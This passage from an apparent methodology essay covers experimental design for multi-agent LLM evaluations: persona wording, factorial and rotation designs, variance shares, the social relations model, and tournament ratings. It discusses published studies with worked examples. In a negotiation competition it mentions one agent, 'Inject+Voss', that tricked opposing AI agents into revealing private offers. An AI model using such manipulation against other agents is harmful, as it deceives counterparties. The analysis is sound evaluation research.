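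Persona prompts raise this problem constantly, because the words that describe a trait also convey other things. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) addressed it while crossing the personality trait of agreeableness with the type of task. Psychologists measure agreeableness with pairs of adjectives such as unkind and kind. In the low-agreeableness condition, the prompt described every agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. Teams of three wrote software, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs negotiated the price of a product.

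A control condition was meant to produce the same trait without the insults, by describing the agents as direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. Coding and research scores are the number of milestones that an AI judge credited to the team, and bargaining scores are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Task and model | No personality prompt | Harsh adjectives | Neutral wording |
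|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Research, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Bargaining, GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
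| Bargaining, DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Bargaining, Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

In the research task, GPT-4o reached 6.9 fewer milestones with the harsh adjectives and 1.6 fewer with the neutral wording of the same trait, so about three quarters of the drop came from the choice of words. For Grok-3 and DeepSeek, the neutral wording caused nearly as large a drop as the harsh one. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o would have attributed most of the drop to the adjectives and missed that the trait itself explains most of it in the other two models.

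That split assumes that the two prompts describe the same trait, which is doubtful. An agent can be candid and sceptical without being selfish, and selfishness should matter most in haggling. A cleaner test would cross the trait with the tone of the description, so that the prompt describes some agreeable agents in flattering terms and others in unflattering terms, such as gullible or submissive. This would separate the main effect of tone from that of the trait.

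Keluskar and colleagues ruled out another explanation of the bargaining results, that the harsh prompt merely worked as an order to refuse. GPT-4o agents with the harsh prompt moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the usual 95%, but then almost never accepted. Agents simply told never to accept moved away from their opening offer in only 63%.

Keluskar and colleagues mainly conclude that coding protects a team from the effects of its own rudeness, because code has to satisfy formal rules however rude the discussion was. GPT-4o fits this well, with a loss of 14% in coding and 66% in research. The contrast is much smaller for Grok-3, which lost 23% and 30%, and DeepSeek, which lost 27% and 40%. (Another table in the paper gives a lower coding baseline for DeepSeek, which would reduce its coding loss to 18%.) Keluskar and colleagues rely partly on the drop being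 statistically significant for three models in research but only for Grok-3 in coding. That does not establish that the drops differ between tasks, which requires a test of the interaction effect. Team size also changed with the task, from three agents to five.

### How the cells multiply

Full crossing becomes expensive because each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Han and colleagues report their costs, which makes it possible to put a price on this. At list prices, the 2,000 games for one model cost between $3.68 (GPT-5.4 Nano) and $67 (Grok 4.20), and the five models together come to about 1.2 cents per game. At that rate, with 50 games per cell:

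| Factors crossed | Cells | Games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models × 4 personas | 16 | 800 | $10 |
| … × 3 wordings of the rules | 48 | 2,400 | $30 |
| … × 5 languages | 240 | 12,000 | $148 |
| … × 4 opponents | 960 | 48,000 | $590 |

Even the design in the last row is practical for short games, but simulated societies take much longer to run. Roytburg and Ippolito needed about 3,500 hours of processor time for 214 runs of a simulated social network, or about 16 hours per run. At that rate, the 48-cell design in the second row, with 50 runs per cell, would take their eight-processor machine nearly seven months.

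So a tester has to choose which factors to include. TRAILS, a published list of simulation choices to vary, is one source of candidates. The experiments above suggest several that are easy to overlook, including the units of the payoffs and the tone of a persona.

A fractional design saves money by running only some of the cells, which the tester picks so that the levels of each factor stay balanced. Suppose someone wants to add a third factor to the example of models A and B, namely two versions of the rules. Full crossing takes eight cells. Half of them would be:

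| Model | Persona | Rules | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | neutral | version 2 | 80% |
| A | ruthless | version 1 | 20% |
| B | neutral | version 1 | 60% |
| B | ruthless | version 2 | 50% |

Every level appears twice, and every pair of levels from two different factors appears once. Suppose the rules make no difference, so the rates are the same as before. The four cells then give the correct main effects for the model (+5) and the persona (−35). But version 2 of the rules averages 65% and version 1 averages 40%, so switching to version 2 appears to add 25 points. This is half of the 50-point interaction effect between model and persona, which this design cannot distinguish from an effect of the rules, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

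Larger fractions can avoid the worst of this confounding. Five factors with two levels each make 32 cells, and a well-chosen 16 of them can estimate all the main effects and two-factor interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. That assumption is risky with language models. In the climate game, the interaction between persona and payoffs was 90 points for one model and zero for two others, so model, persona and payoffs had a three-factor interaction. Fractional designs are therefore safest for a first screening of many candidate factors, before fully crossing the few that seem to matter.

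### Rotating models over personas

When several models share one run, the tester also has to decide which agent gets which model. Rotation keeps any role from belonging to a single model, as happened in Emergence AI's mixed town. The tester divides the personas into as many blocks as there are models, and moves the models along by one block in each run:

| | Personas in block 1 | Personas in block 2 | Personas in block 3 |
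|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| **Run 2** | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| **Run 3** | Model C | Model A | Model B |

After three runs, every persona has run on every model. The rotation needs only three of the six possible ways to assign three models to three blocks. With four models, it needs four of 24. Every run also has the same mix of models.

The agents a persona interacts with still differ slightly whenever its model changes. When a persona in block 1 moves from model A to model B, the rest of its block moves too, and some of its neighbours in other blocks now run on model A. Averaging over many personas and rotations reduces the importance of any particular neighbour, but it does not remove this difference.

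### Five models on a simulated social network

Roytburg and Ippolito applied rotation to their closed copy of Moltbook. They used five open models of similar size and built each agent's persona from a real Moltbook account's name, bio and up to five of its old posts. The prompts never named the model. At each of 100 steps, about 30% of the agents became active, received a feed of posts and wrote a post or comment. The runs used either two models with 20 agents (100 runs), three models with 30 agents (90 runs) or four models with 40 agents (24 runs).

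The measure was the number of comments an agent received per post, because a total count would have favored agents that posted a lot. For the same reason, the software temporarily barred a model's agents from posting if they had written more than their share.

In the runs with two or three models, gpt-oss-20b drew the most comments in 94% of the runs it took part in, and its agents received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. Magistral-Small did poorly, with the same persona averaging 8.9 comments per post on Magistral-Small and 11.5 on gpt-oss-20b.

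Roytburg and Ippolito calculated variance shares to compare the model with the persona. A variance share is the fraction of the spread in outcomes statistically attributed to one factor. To calculate it, one predicts each agent's result from the average for its model (or its persona) and measures how much of the spread the prediction removes.

| | 2 models, 20 agents | 3 models, 30 agents | 4 models, 40 agents |
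|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Model, cross-validated | 6.7% | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| Persona, cross-validated | 6.8% | 2.5% | −7.0% |

The cross-validated figures correct for a bias in favour of personas. There were 43 personas and at most five models, and a factor with many levels can fit chance patterns in the data. Cross-validation estimates the averages from four fifths of the data and uses them to predict the remaining fifth. The −7.0% means that predictions based on an agent's persona were worse than guessing the overall average every time. (These figures also measure each agent relative to others in its run, so they are not strictly comparable with the first two rows.)

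The personas did affect what the agents wrote. A simple classifier given only the text picked the right persona out of 43 in 33% of cases, compared with 2% by guessing. It picked the right model out of five in 92% of cases.

Roytburg and Ippolito then asked how a model attracts comments. They predicted engagement from the length of an agent's posts, its style of vocabulary, its model and its persona. Together these accounted for 26% of the variation in engagement. Leaving out the model reduced that by only 0.1 percentage points, so once length and style are known, knowing the model adds almost nothing to the prediction. They conclude that models draw engagement through what they write.

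This was nearly inevitable, since other agents could see a post but not the model behind it. It is more useful to know that crude measures such as length and vocabulary capture nearly all of the model's contribution. In the runs with four models, adjusting for length alone cut gpt-oss's lead roughly in half.

The result also depends on the rules. In test runs with three models and no limit on posting, GLM-4 flooded the site, and gpt-oss, which had received 27% more comments than expected under random mixing, received 52% fewer. In another test, every agent saw the same ranked feed instead of a partly randomised one, and Qwen agents' preference for gpt-oss posts disappeared. Roytburg and Ippolito present these tests as checks on their method, and they are right that post volume and feed ranking can mask how appealing a post is. But the tests also show an interaction between model and environment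 large enough to reverse the models' ranking.

### Does the model matter more when there are more models?

The paper claims that the influence of the model grows as more models are added. But the number of agents also grew, from 20 to 30 to 40, so either change could explain the result. Runs with two models and 40 agents, or four models and 20 agents, would separate the two effects.

Part of the growth would occur even if gpt-oss's advantage over each rival model stayed constant. In the runs with two models, gpt-oss agents received 65% of all comments, or 1.86 times as many as their rivals. With the same advantage over each rival, they would receive 1.86/3.86 = 48% of comments among three models and 1.86/4.86 = 38% among four. Proportional shares are 50%, 33% and 25% for two, three and four models, so gpt-oss would receive 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 times its proportional share. The observed multiples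 were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, so a constant advantage accounts for most of the increase from two models to three, but little of the increase from three to four.

The choice of models probably explains some of the rest. Five models make ten possible pairs, and gpt-oss is in only four of them, but it took part in all 24 of the original runs with four models. Whether an agent runs on gpt-oss accounts for 0.8% of the spread with two models, 9.3% with three and 28.8% with four. Those 24 runs also left out Gemma, which had ranked near the middle. Roytburg and Ippolito did 39 more runs that included Gemma and left out one of the others. Magistral received only 30% of its proportional share when Gemma was missing, but 81% when Qwen was missing instead. The lead of gpt-oss was more stable, and it came first in 58 of all 63 runs with four models.

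Another reason to doubt that the share rises with the number of models is that it is almost flat when the calculation also takes into account which other models were in the run: 27.8% with two models, 26.7% with three and 31.7% with four. That measure is imperfect because it also picks up differences between runs in the total number of comments, and the cross-validated figures, which exclude those differences, do rise. The experiment is good evidence that some models attract more comments than others whatever persona they have, but much weaker evidence that this effect grows with the number of models.

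### What a variance share depends on

Variance shares are popular because they seem to rank causes by importance. In the example of models A and B, the persona accounts for 65% of the variance among the four cells, the interaction effect for 33% and the model for 1.3%. By this measure the model hardly matters, although switching it changes cooperation by 20 or 30 points, depending on the persona.

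If the tester replaces the ruthless persona with a stern one, with which model A cooperates 70% of the time and model B 50%, the model's share rises to 80% and the persona's falls to 20%. The models haven't changed, but the milder persona reduces the spread due to personas.

The same is true of the social network data. When Roytburg and Ippolito dropped all runs containing Magistral, the model's share in the runs with two models rose from 10.2% to 25.2%. When they dropped GLM-4 instead, it fell to 2.3%, well below the persona's 13.3%. So which factor has the larger share depends on which five models were in the study. It presumably depends on the personas too. All of them came from one forum for AI agents, and a pool that included, for example, both a swindler and a scrupulously honest persona might have given personas a much larger share.

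Han and colleagues' decomposition is similarly sensitive to which models are included. The payoff scale's main effect accounts for 5.8% of the spread, and its interaction with the model accounts for 17.9%. Without Grok, the main effect drops to 0.9% and is no longer statistically significant, although each remaining model still responds to the scale. Their table gives no share for persona because they averaged over personas before calculating the shares, but in the same data, changing one word of the persona moved Qwen's cooperation by 73 points.

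## Round-robin designs for separating an agent from its opponents

A tester can also treat the opponent as a factor. In a round robin, every agent meets every other agent, so each serves as both the agent under study and an opponent. The results form a square table in which each row shows how one agent behaved towards the others and each column shows how the others behaved towards one agent. Psychologists use such tables to study groups of people. If Ann talks a lot with Ben, she may be talkative, he may be a good listener, or the two may get on well.

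### The social relations model

The usual way to analyse such a table is the social relations model, which the psychologists Kenny and La Voie set out in 1984. The outcome for agent *i* in its *k*-th meeting with agent *j* is

y_ijk = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijk.

- *m* is the average over the whole table.
- a_i is the actor effect, or how far *i*'s behaviour departs from the average whomever it meets.
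- b_j is the opponent effect (psychologists call it the partner effect), or how far *j* shifts the behaviour of whoever meets it.
- g_ij is the pair effect, or what is special about *i*'s behaviour towards *j*. In factorial terms, it is the interaction effect between actor and opponent.
- e_ijk is noise, which differs from one meeting to the next.

Suppose the outcome is how often one agent lies to another. A large actor effect means that an agent lies often to all its opponents, because of its model, persona or tools. The tester can only tell which of these is responsible by varying them too. A gullible agent may have a large opponent effect, meaning that others lie to it often, even if it never lies itself. A pair effect could arise if one agent's trick works on only one other model. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites the social relations model as a reason to study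 what an AI agent writes in response to a particular partner, and not just to its own role description.

If each pair meets only once, the pair effect can't be separated from noise. Suppose an agent cooperates in 10 of 25 single-round games (40%) with one opponent, when the actor and opponent effects predict 30%. With 25 games, the standard error is about 10 points, so the 10-point excess could easily be chance. With 400 games, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the same excess would be good evidence of a pair effect.

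Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019), in *A Dyadic IRT Model*, offer an alternative when repeated meetings are impractical. They take several measurements from each meeting, such as the answers to several questions after a speed date, and treat what the answers have in common as one person's underlying attitude to the other. This removes the noise in individual answers, but an accident that affected the whole meeting would still look like a pair effect. AI agents can usually avoid this problem by meeting again from a fresh start.

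### A worked example

Here are invented cooperation rates for four agents. Each row shows how often one agent cooperated with each of the four, including a copy of itself, over enough games that noise is negligible.

| | with A | with B | with C | with D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| **B cooperates** | 55% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| **C cooperates** | 50% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 45% |
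| **D cooperates** | 25% | 40% | 35% | 0% | 25% |
| **Column mean** | 55% | 60% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

An agent's actor effect is its row mean minus the overall mean of 50%, and its opponent effect is its column mean minus 50%.

| | Actor effect | Opponent effect |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | +20 | +5 |
| **B** | +10 | +10 |
| **C** | −5 | 0 |
| **D** | −25 | −15 |

From these figures, C should cooperate with D in 50 − 5 − 15 = 30% of games. It does so in 40%, so the pair effect is +10 points. D should cooperate with C in 50 − 25 + 0 = 25% of games and does so in 35%, so its pair effect is also +10. Both agents cooperate less than average overall, but they cooperate with each other more often than their records would suggest.

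The table also shows that a row mean can hide how an agent's behaviour varies by opponent. A looks 10 points more cooperative than B on average, but the two behave identically towards C and D, so the whole gap comes from their meetings with A and B.

### Two kinds of reciprocity

The model also includes two correlations. Generalised reciprocity is the correlation between agents' actor effects and their opponent effects. It is positive if agents that cooperate a lot also receive a lot of cooperation, and it is 0.91 in the example. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two pair effects within a pair. It is positive if an agent that treats one opponent unusually well also gets unusually good treatment from that opponent. It is about 0.5 in the example because C and D favour each other but some other pairs are lopsided.

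Generalised and dyadic reciprocity can differ a lot in real data. In *Tutorial*, Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) analyse a survey in which 33 employees of a technology firm reported which colleagues they turned to for advice. Differences in how readily people sought advice accounted for about 14% of the variance, differences in how often others sought their advice for about 43%, and differences between pairs, including noise, for the remaining 43%. Generalised reciprocity was 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.21, so it may be close to zero. Dyadic reciprocity was 0.73. People who sought a lot of advice were not clearly consulted more by others, but if one person consulted another, the second often consulted the first.

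AI agents playing a repeated game often show both kinds of reciprocity because they react to each other. These reactions also make an actor effect harder to interpret. Tit for Tat, a classic strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Suspicious Tit for Tat does the same but defects in the first round.

| | with Tit for Tat | with Suspicious Tit for Tat |
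|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat cooperates** | 100% | 50% |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat cooperates** | 50% | 0% |

When the two strategies meet, they take turns defecting. Their actor effects are +25 and −25, a gap of 50 points between strategies that differ only in their opening move. The later rounds repeat that initial difference. An actor effect therefore includes the consequences of how others respond to the agent, and it can greatly exaggerate differences in the agents' own dispositions. Comparing only first moves or giving the agents scripted opponents avoids this.

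### What changes without self-play

Many tournaments leave the diagonal of the table empty. Simple row means are then slightly unfair, because each agent misses a different opponent. D never has to face D, which draws out the least cooperation. If there are *n* agents and no pair effects, the row mean of agent *i* is

m + a_i − b_i/(n − 1),

and its column mean is m + b_i − a_i/(n − 1). Solving the two equations for four agents gives

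a_i = 9/8 × (row mean − m) + 3/8 × (column mean − m),

where all the means now exclude self-play. In the example *m* becomes 49.2%. A's row mean is 63.3% and its column mean is 43.3%, so its actor effect is +13.8. D's is −18.8. The raw row means put the two agents 30 points apart, and the correction makes it 32.5. With 24 agents the correction is tiny, since it involves only a 23rd of each opponent effect.

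More importantly, excluding self-play changes what the effects measure. With self-play included, the gap between A and D was 45 points, partly because A cooperated with itself 90% of the time and D never cooperated with itself. Excluding self-play also shrinks the pair effect of C with D from 10 points to 3.3, although C's behaviour towards D has not changed. Whether to include self-play therefore depends on the question. If many copies of one model will work side by side, as they often do, their interactions with each other matter a lot. But evaluators should report self-play results separately, since one unusual result can shift every other effect in the table.

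### Why self-play alone is not enough

Testing agents only against copies of themselves fills in only the diagonal of the table. Each diagonal entry is the sum m + a_i + b_i + g_ii, and these data can't separate the four terms. In the example, A cooperates 90 points more than D in self-play, with 45 points coming from the difference in actor effects, 20 from the difference in opponent effects and 25 from the difference in g_ii, the effect specific to an agent playing its own copy. A tester who saw only self-play might conclude that A is 90 points more cooperative than D, which is twice the gap in actor effects.

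Han and colleagues' experiment on payoff scales used this design. Self-play results can still be useful. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiation skill, uses what it calls mirror-play to measure how much value two copies of a model create together. Pairs of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more than pairs of humans. The researchers then added software to guide the models through the negotiation, and no model's pairs did significantly worse than the human pairs. But both negotiators got the software, so the improvement could have come from better proposals, better responses to proposals, or a combination that works only when both sides have it. Giving the software to one side at a time would distinguish these explanations. *PieArena* ranks the models using matches between different models.

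### The same table in plant breeding

Plant breeders had worked out much of this earlier. In a diallel cross, a breeder mates a set of plant lines with one another in every combination and measures the offspring. The geneticist Bruce Griffing gave the standard analysis in 1956. A line's general combining ability (GCA) is how much it adds on average to its crosses, and the specific combining ability (SCA) of two lines is how far their cross departs from the sum:

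yield of i × j = m + GCA_i + GCA_j + SCA_ij.

If crosses average 8 tonnes per hectare and two lines have general combining abilities of +0.6 and +0.2, their cross should yield 8.8 tonnes. If it yields 9.5, the specific combining ability is +0.7. A breeder can pick good parents from a few crosses when general ability explains most of the differences in yield, but if specific ability dominates, the breeder has to try the combinations to find the best hybrid.

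A cross between two plant lines has a single yield, so breeders can't separate what a line does from what it brings out in the other line. The same holds for outcomes that two AI agents share, such as the total value of a deal or the quality of a program they wrote together. The analysis therefore gives each agent one general effect instead of an actor effect and an opponent effect.

Griffing distinguished four designs by whether the breeder includes the parent lines (the diagonal of the crossing table) and whether each cross is made in both directions, with each line serving once as the mother. Ten lines need 100 combinations with parents and both directions, 90 with both directions but no parents, 55 with parents and one direction, and 45 with one direction and no parents. Inbred parents usually yield much less than hybrids, so including them changes the estimates, just as including self-play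 does for agents. Swapping which line is the mother corresponds to swapping the agents' roles, such as buyer and seller.

### When every pairing costs too much

The number of pairings in a round robin grows with the square of the number of agents, and forty agents make 780 pairs. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social network needed 16 processor-hours per run. At that rate, one run per pair would take about 12,500 processor-hours. Gin and colleagues describe designs with fewer pairings and the conditions these must meet to estimate all parts of the social relations model. Each agent must face several opponents, each opponent must face several agents, and the data must record how both members of a pair behave toward each other.

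| Design for 40 agents | Pairs | Which agents' actor effects can be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 780 | All |
| Two blocks of 20, with meetings only between blocks | 400 | Those in the same block |
| Ten separate groups of four | 60 | Those in the same group |
| Agents in a circle, each meeting the three nearest on either side | 120 | All, but less precisely |
| Self-play only | 40 | None |

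A block design suits agents with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, but it provides no way to compare a buyer with a seller. Adding 10 points to every buyer's actor effect and subtracting 10 from every seller's opponent effect leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the data cannot rule out either set of effects.

Dividing agents into separate groups has a similar weakness, because agents in different groups face different opponents. Putting one or two reference agents in every group fixes this by giving all agents some opponents in common. Random assignment to groups also helps if the aim is to estimate how much agents vary rather than to rank particular agents.

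### Rankings that go in circles

In a contest, one agent's win is the other's loss. An agent that often wins therefore gives its opponents few wins, and its opponent effect is just its actor effect with the sign reversed. This is why a single rating can describe each player. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating *r* and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

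An Elo lead of 400 points means a predicted win rate of 91%. The ratings don't capture any effects specific to a pair of agents. In contests, these effects appear as cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win rates only if the table contains no cycles. Its real example of a cycle involves two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen.

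| | against AlphaGo (value network) | against AlphaGo (policy network) | against Zen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo (value network) wins** | – | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| **AlphaGo (policy network) wins** | 30% | – | 100% | 65% |
| **Zen wins** | 60% | 0% | – | 30% |

The AlphaGo version with the policy network has the best average but loses 70% of its games against the version with the value network. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the policy-network version a 59% chance of winning this pairing, and also wrongly favoured the value-network version over Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues added two more numbers per program to capture cycles, and the predicted favourite was then correct in all three pairings. Extra numbers always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them, so this result shows that the method can describe the cycle, but not how well it would predict new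 games.

When there are cycles, the ranking also depends on who else took part. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, and the favoured player wins 99% of the time. All three then win 50% of their games. If a second scissors player joins, paper's win rate drops to (99 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34% and rock's rises to 66%. Rock now looks like the best choice, although none of the original players has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues use an example like this to warn that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by adding copies of agents that it beats.

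Nash averaging scores each agent against a mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In rock, paper, scissors, each player gets a weight of one third. If a second scissors player is added, the two scissors players split that third equally, and all the scores remain equal.

This protects against copies, but the resulting pool may not resemble the opponents an agent will meet in use. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score depends only on its results against that agent. Small changes in the win rates can also change the weights sharply. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, such a change moves one agent's share from half the weight to all of it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may in effect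 judge agents on a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others, and that it provides no way to give important tasks more weight. For attribution, it seems better to publish the whole table and weight the opponents by how often the agent is likely to meet them.

Cycles can also come from pooling results from different situations. Suppose one judge prefers X to Y to Z, a second Y to Z to X, and a third Z to X to Y. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) develops a version of Nash averaging that lets preferences vary with the context. It tests the method on five driving agents in 256 settings, using three simulated judges, each consistent. Before attributing a cycle to how agents affect each other, a tester should check whether it still appears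 within a single game, role and set of rules.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first six each started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, which played all 276 possible matches. These tournaments had five phases, and between phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored poorly lost them. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round.

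The strongest result comes from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.2%. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, and this gap is almost entirely an actor effect. There is weaker evidence about how GPT-4o-mini responded to being exploited. It cooperated in 16.7% of such cases, but that figure seems to rest on only six decisions.

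Longer matches are harder to interpret. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model by a "strategic fingerprint", the rate at which it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These rates partly account for the opponent's behavior, but they are pooled across all opponents. This pooling matters, for example, in the seventh tournament, which used three language models, one classic strategy and a random player, with the same 10% chance of ending as one of the earlier tournaments.

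| Cooperates after … | GPT-4o-mini, mostly classic opponents | GPT-4o-mini, mostly AI opponents | Gemini, mostly classic opponents | Gemini, mostly AI opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| only the opponent defected | 15.5% | 47.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| only the model defected | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| both defected | 8.9% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

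GPT-4o-mini forgave a defection three times as often when its opponents were other language models, so its fingerprint depends partly on its opponents. A model probably responds differently to one defection after a long run of cooperation than to a fifth defection in a row, but the fingerprint counts both the same way. Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o-mini in both settings, which is better evidence of an actor effect than either number alone.

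Gemini's overall cooperation rate rose from 85% to 93% when it played the other models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it realised its opponents were not simple programs. More cooperative opponents would also raise the rate, because both models nearly always keep cooperating after a round in which both players cooperated. Having Gemini play the same opponents with and without being told what they are would distinguish the two explanations.

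The design could be used to learn more than the published averages show. Gemini cooperated in 70% of its moves against Grim Trigger, a strategy that never forgives a defection, compared with 85% overall. Grim Trigger may lower everyone's cooperation, or the drop may be specific to this pair. Distinguishing the two requires the other agents' cooperation rates against Grim Trigger. Anyone could compute these from the match data Payne and Alloui-Cros released, preferably using the first phase, in which all strategies have equal numbers, because the mix of opponents differs in later phases. Each tournament ran only once, though, so it is unknown how much its later phases would vary by chance.

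Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play against 240 classic strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They repeated every pairing 20 times, which is enough to look for large pair effects. But they do not name the models and mostly report results averaged over opponents, so readers cannot separate even the actor effects.

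The appendix lists cooperation rates for 13 strategies, but it is unclear whose behaviour they describe. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is listed at 100%, which it could not reach in a tournament that includes a constant defector. If the figures are instead the language models' rates against each strategy, the models cooperated every time with the constant cooperator and never with the constant defector, even though they could not have known in the first round which one they faced. The comparison with ten human players is also inconsistent. In the introduction, the language models are slower than humans to adapt to a change of strategy, but in the results they adapt in 3.7 rounds and humans in 5.4.

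### A negotiation competition with 451 agents

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) organised what is probably the largest round robin of AI agents, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The 278 participants wrote instructions for 451 negotiating agents across the competition's rounds. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the main competition, each agent met every other agent twice in every scenario. The main competition and the preliminary round together produced 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, so differences between them come from their instructions.

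Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was, then used the two scores to predict results. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more points. The regressions leave out the opponent's scores, but this hardly biases the estimates for an agent's own warmth, because every agent in a round robin meets nearly the same pool of opponents. The omission would be a serious flaw if agents had met different opponents.

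One of their outcomes, the other side's satisfaction, measures an opponent effect. An agent called Inject+Voss, which tricked its opponents into revealing their private offers, claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. Its large actor effect depended on its opponents' vulnerability to the trick and might disappear against opponents that resist it.

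The regressions do not show whether an agent's warmth helps more with some opponents than others. Adding the opponent's warmth as a predictor would give an estimate of how much an agent gains from meeting a warm opponent, and adding the product of both agents' warmth scores would show whether two warm agents do especially well together. Because each pair met twice, pair effects could in principle be separated from noise if both agents kept the same role. If they swapped roles, each pair has only one result per role, so pair effects cannot be separated from noise.

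The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so the warmer agents' instructions may also have differed in other ways. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to be a therapist, build rapport and use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. Its success could be due to the warmth or to the instruction to use what it learned. A cleaner test would add and remove warm wording in otherwise identical instructions.

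Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. They may have made bigger concessions, or they may have closed harder deals. Suppose a cold agent closes only easy negotiations, worth 8 points each, while a warm one closes those and an equal number of hard ones worth 2 points each. The warm agent averages 5 points per deal and the cold agent 8, even though they earned the same in the negotiations both closed. Since all the agents met the same opponents, Vaccaro and colleagues could check for this effect by comparing agents only against opponents with whom both reached a deal.

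### Separate ratings for separate roles

A more recent tournament balances roles as well as opponents. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to games with secret teams such as Werewolf, in 4,588 episodes. No model played against itself. In games for two players or two teams, each pair of models met six times per game, and in the team games each model played both sides equally often.

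The overall ranking is a poor guide to how models rank in some games. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games, including one about smuggling goods past an inspector. Ratings also varied by role. In Resistance, where most players try to keep hidden spies off their missions, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B had similar ratings as spies, at 1,076 and 1,050. When playing against the spies, GPT-5-mini was the best model at 1,296 and Qwen2.5-3B the worst at 603. A single rating for the game would not have shown that the two models differ mainly in one role.

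The ratings use an Elo-type formula, so they leave out pair effects. Six episodes per pair are too few to estimate these effects for one game, since a win rate based on six episodes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Teams also have the same confound as the simulated towns, because one model fills every seat on a team. He and colleagues can report how a single-model team performs, but measuring a single agent's contribution would require teams that mix models.

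## Scripted opponents, live opponents and what an agent is told about them

A round robin shows how an agent behaves with whichever opponents took part. A tester can also choose the opponent to suit the question. A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule, while a live one is an AI agent. Live opponents react in ways the tester did not specify, so the effect of a small change in one agent can grow or shrink as the two respond to each other.

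### What each kind of opponent measures

Take the toy agent with cooperation rates of 90% and 20% again, and let it respond to its partner's previous move. Two such agents settle where *y* = 0.2 + 0.7*y*, which is 66.7%. Now suppose a new persona adds 5 points to both of the agent's rates, making them 95% and 25%. The measured effect depends on the opponent:

| Opponent | Old persona | New persona | Effect |
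|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of a partner that cooperated 66.7% of the time | 66.7% | 71.7% | +5.0 |
| Live partner that keeps the old persona | 66.7% | 76.5% | +9.8 |
| Live partner that also gets the new persona | 66.7% | 83.3% | +16.7 |
| Tit for Tat | 66.7% | 83.3% | +16.7 |

The recording isolates the agent's own response. A live partner responds to the agent's extra cooperation by cooperating more, which raises the agent's cooperation rate again. If the partner also gets the new persona, the change in its own behavior also adds to the total. A script removes feedback only if it ignores the agent's moves, and Tit for Tat is a script that reacts to them.

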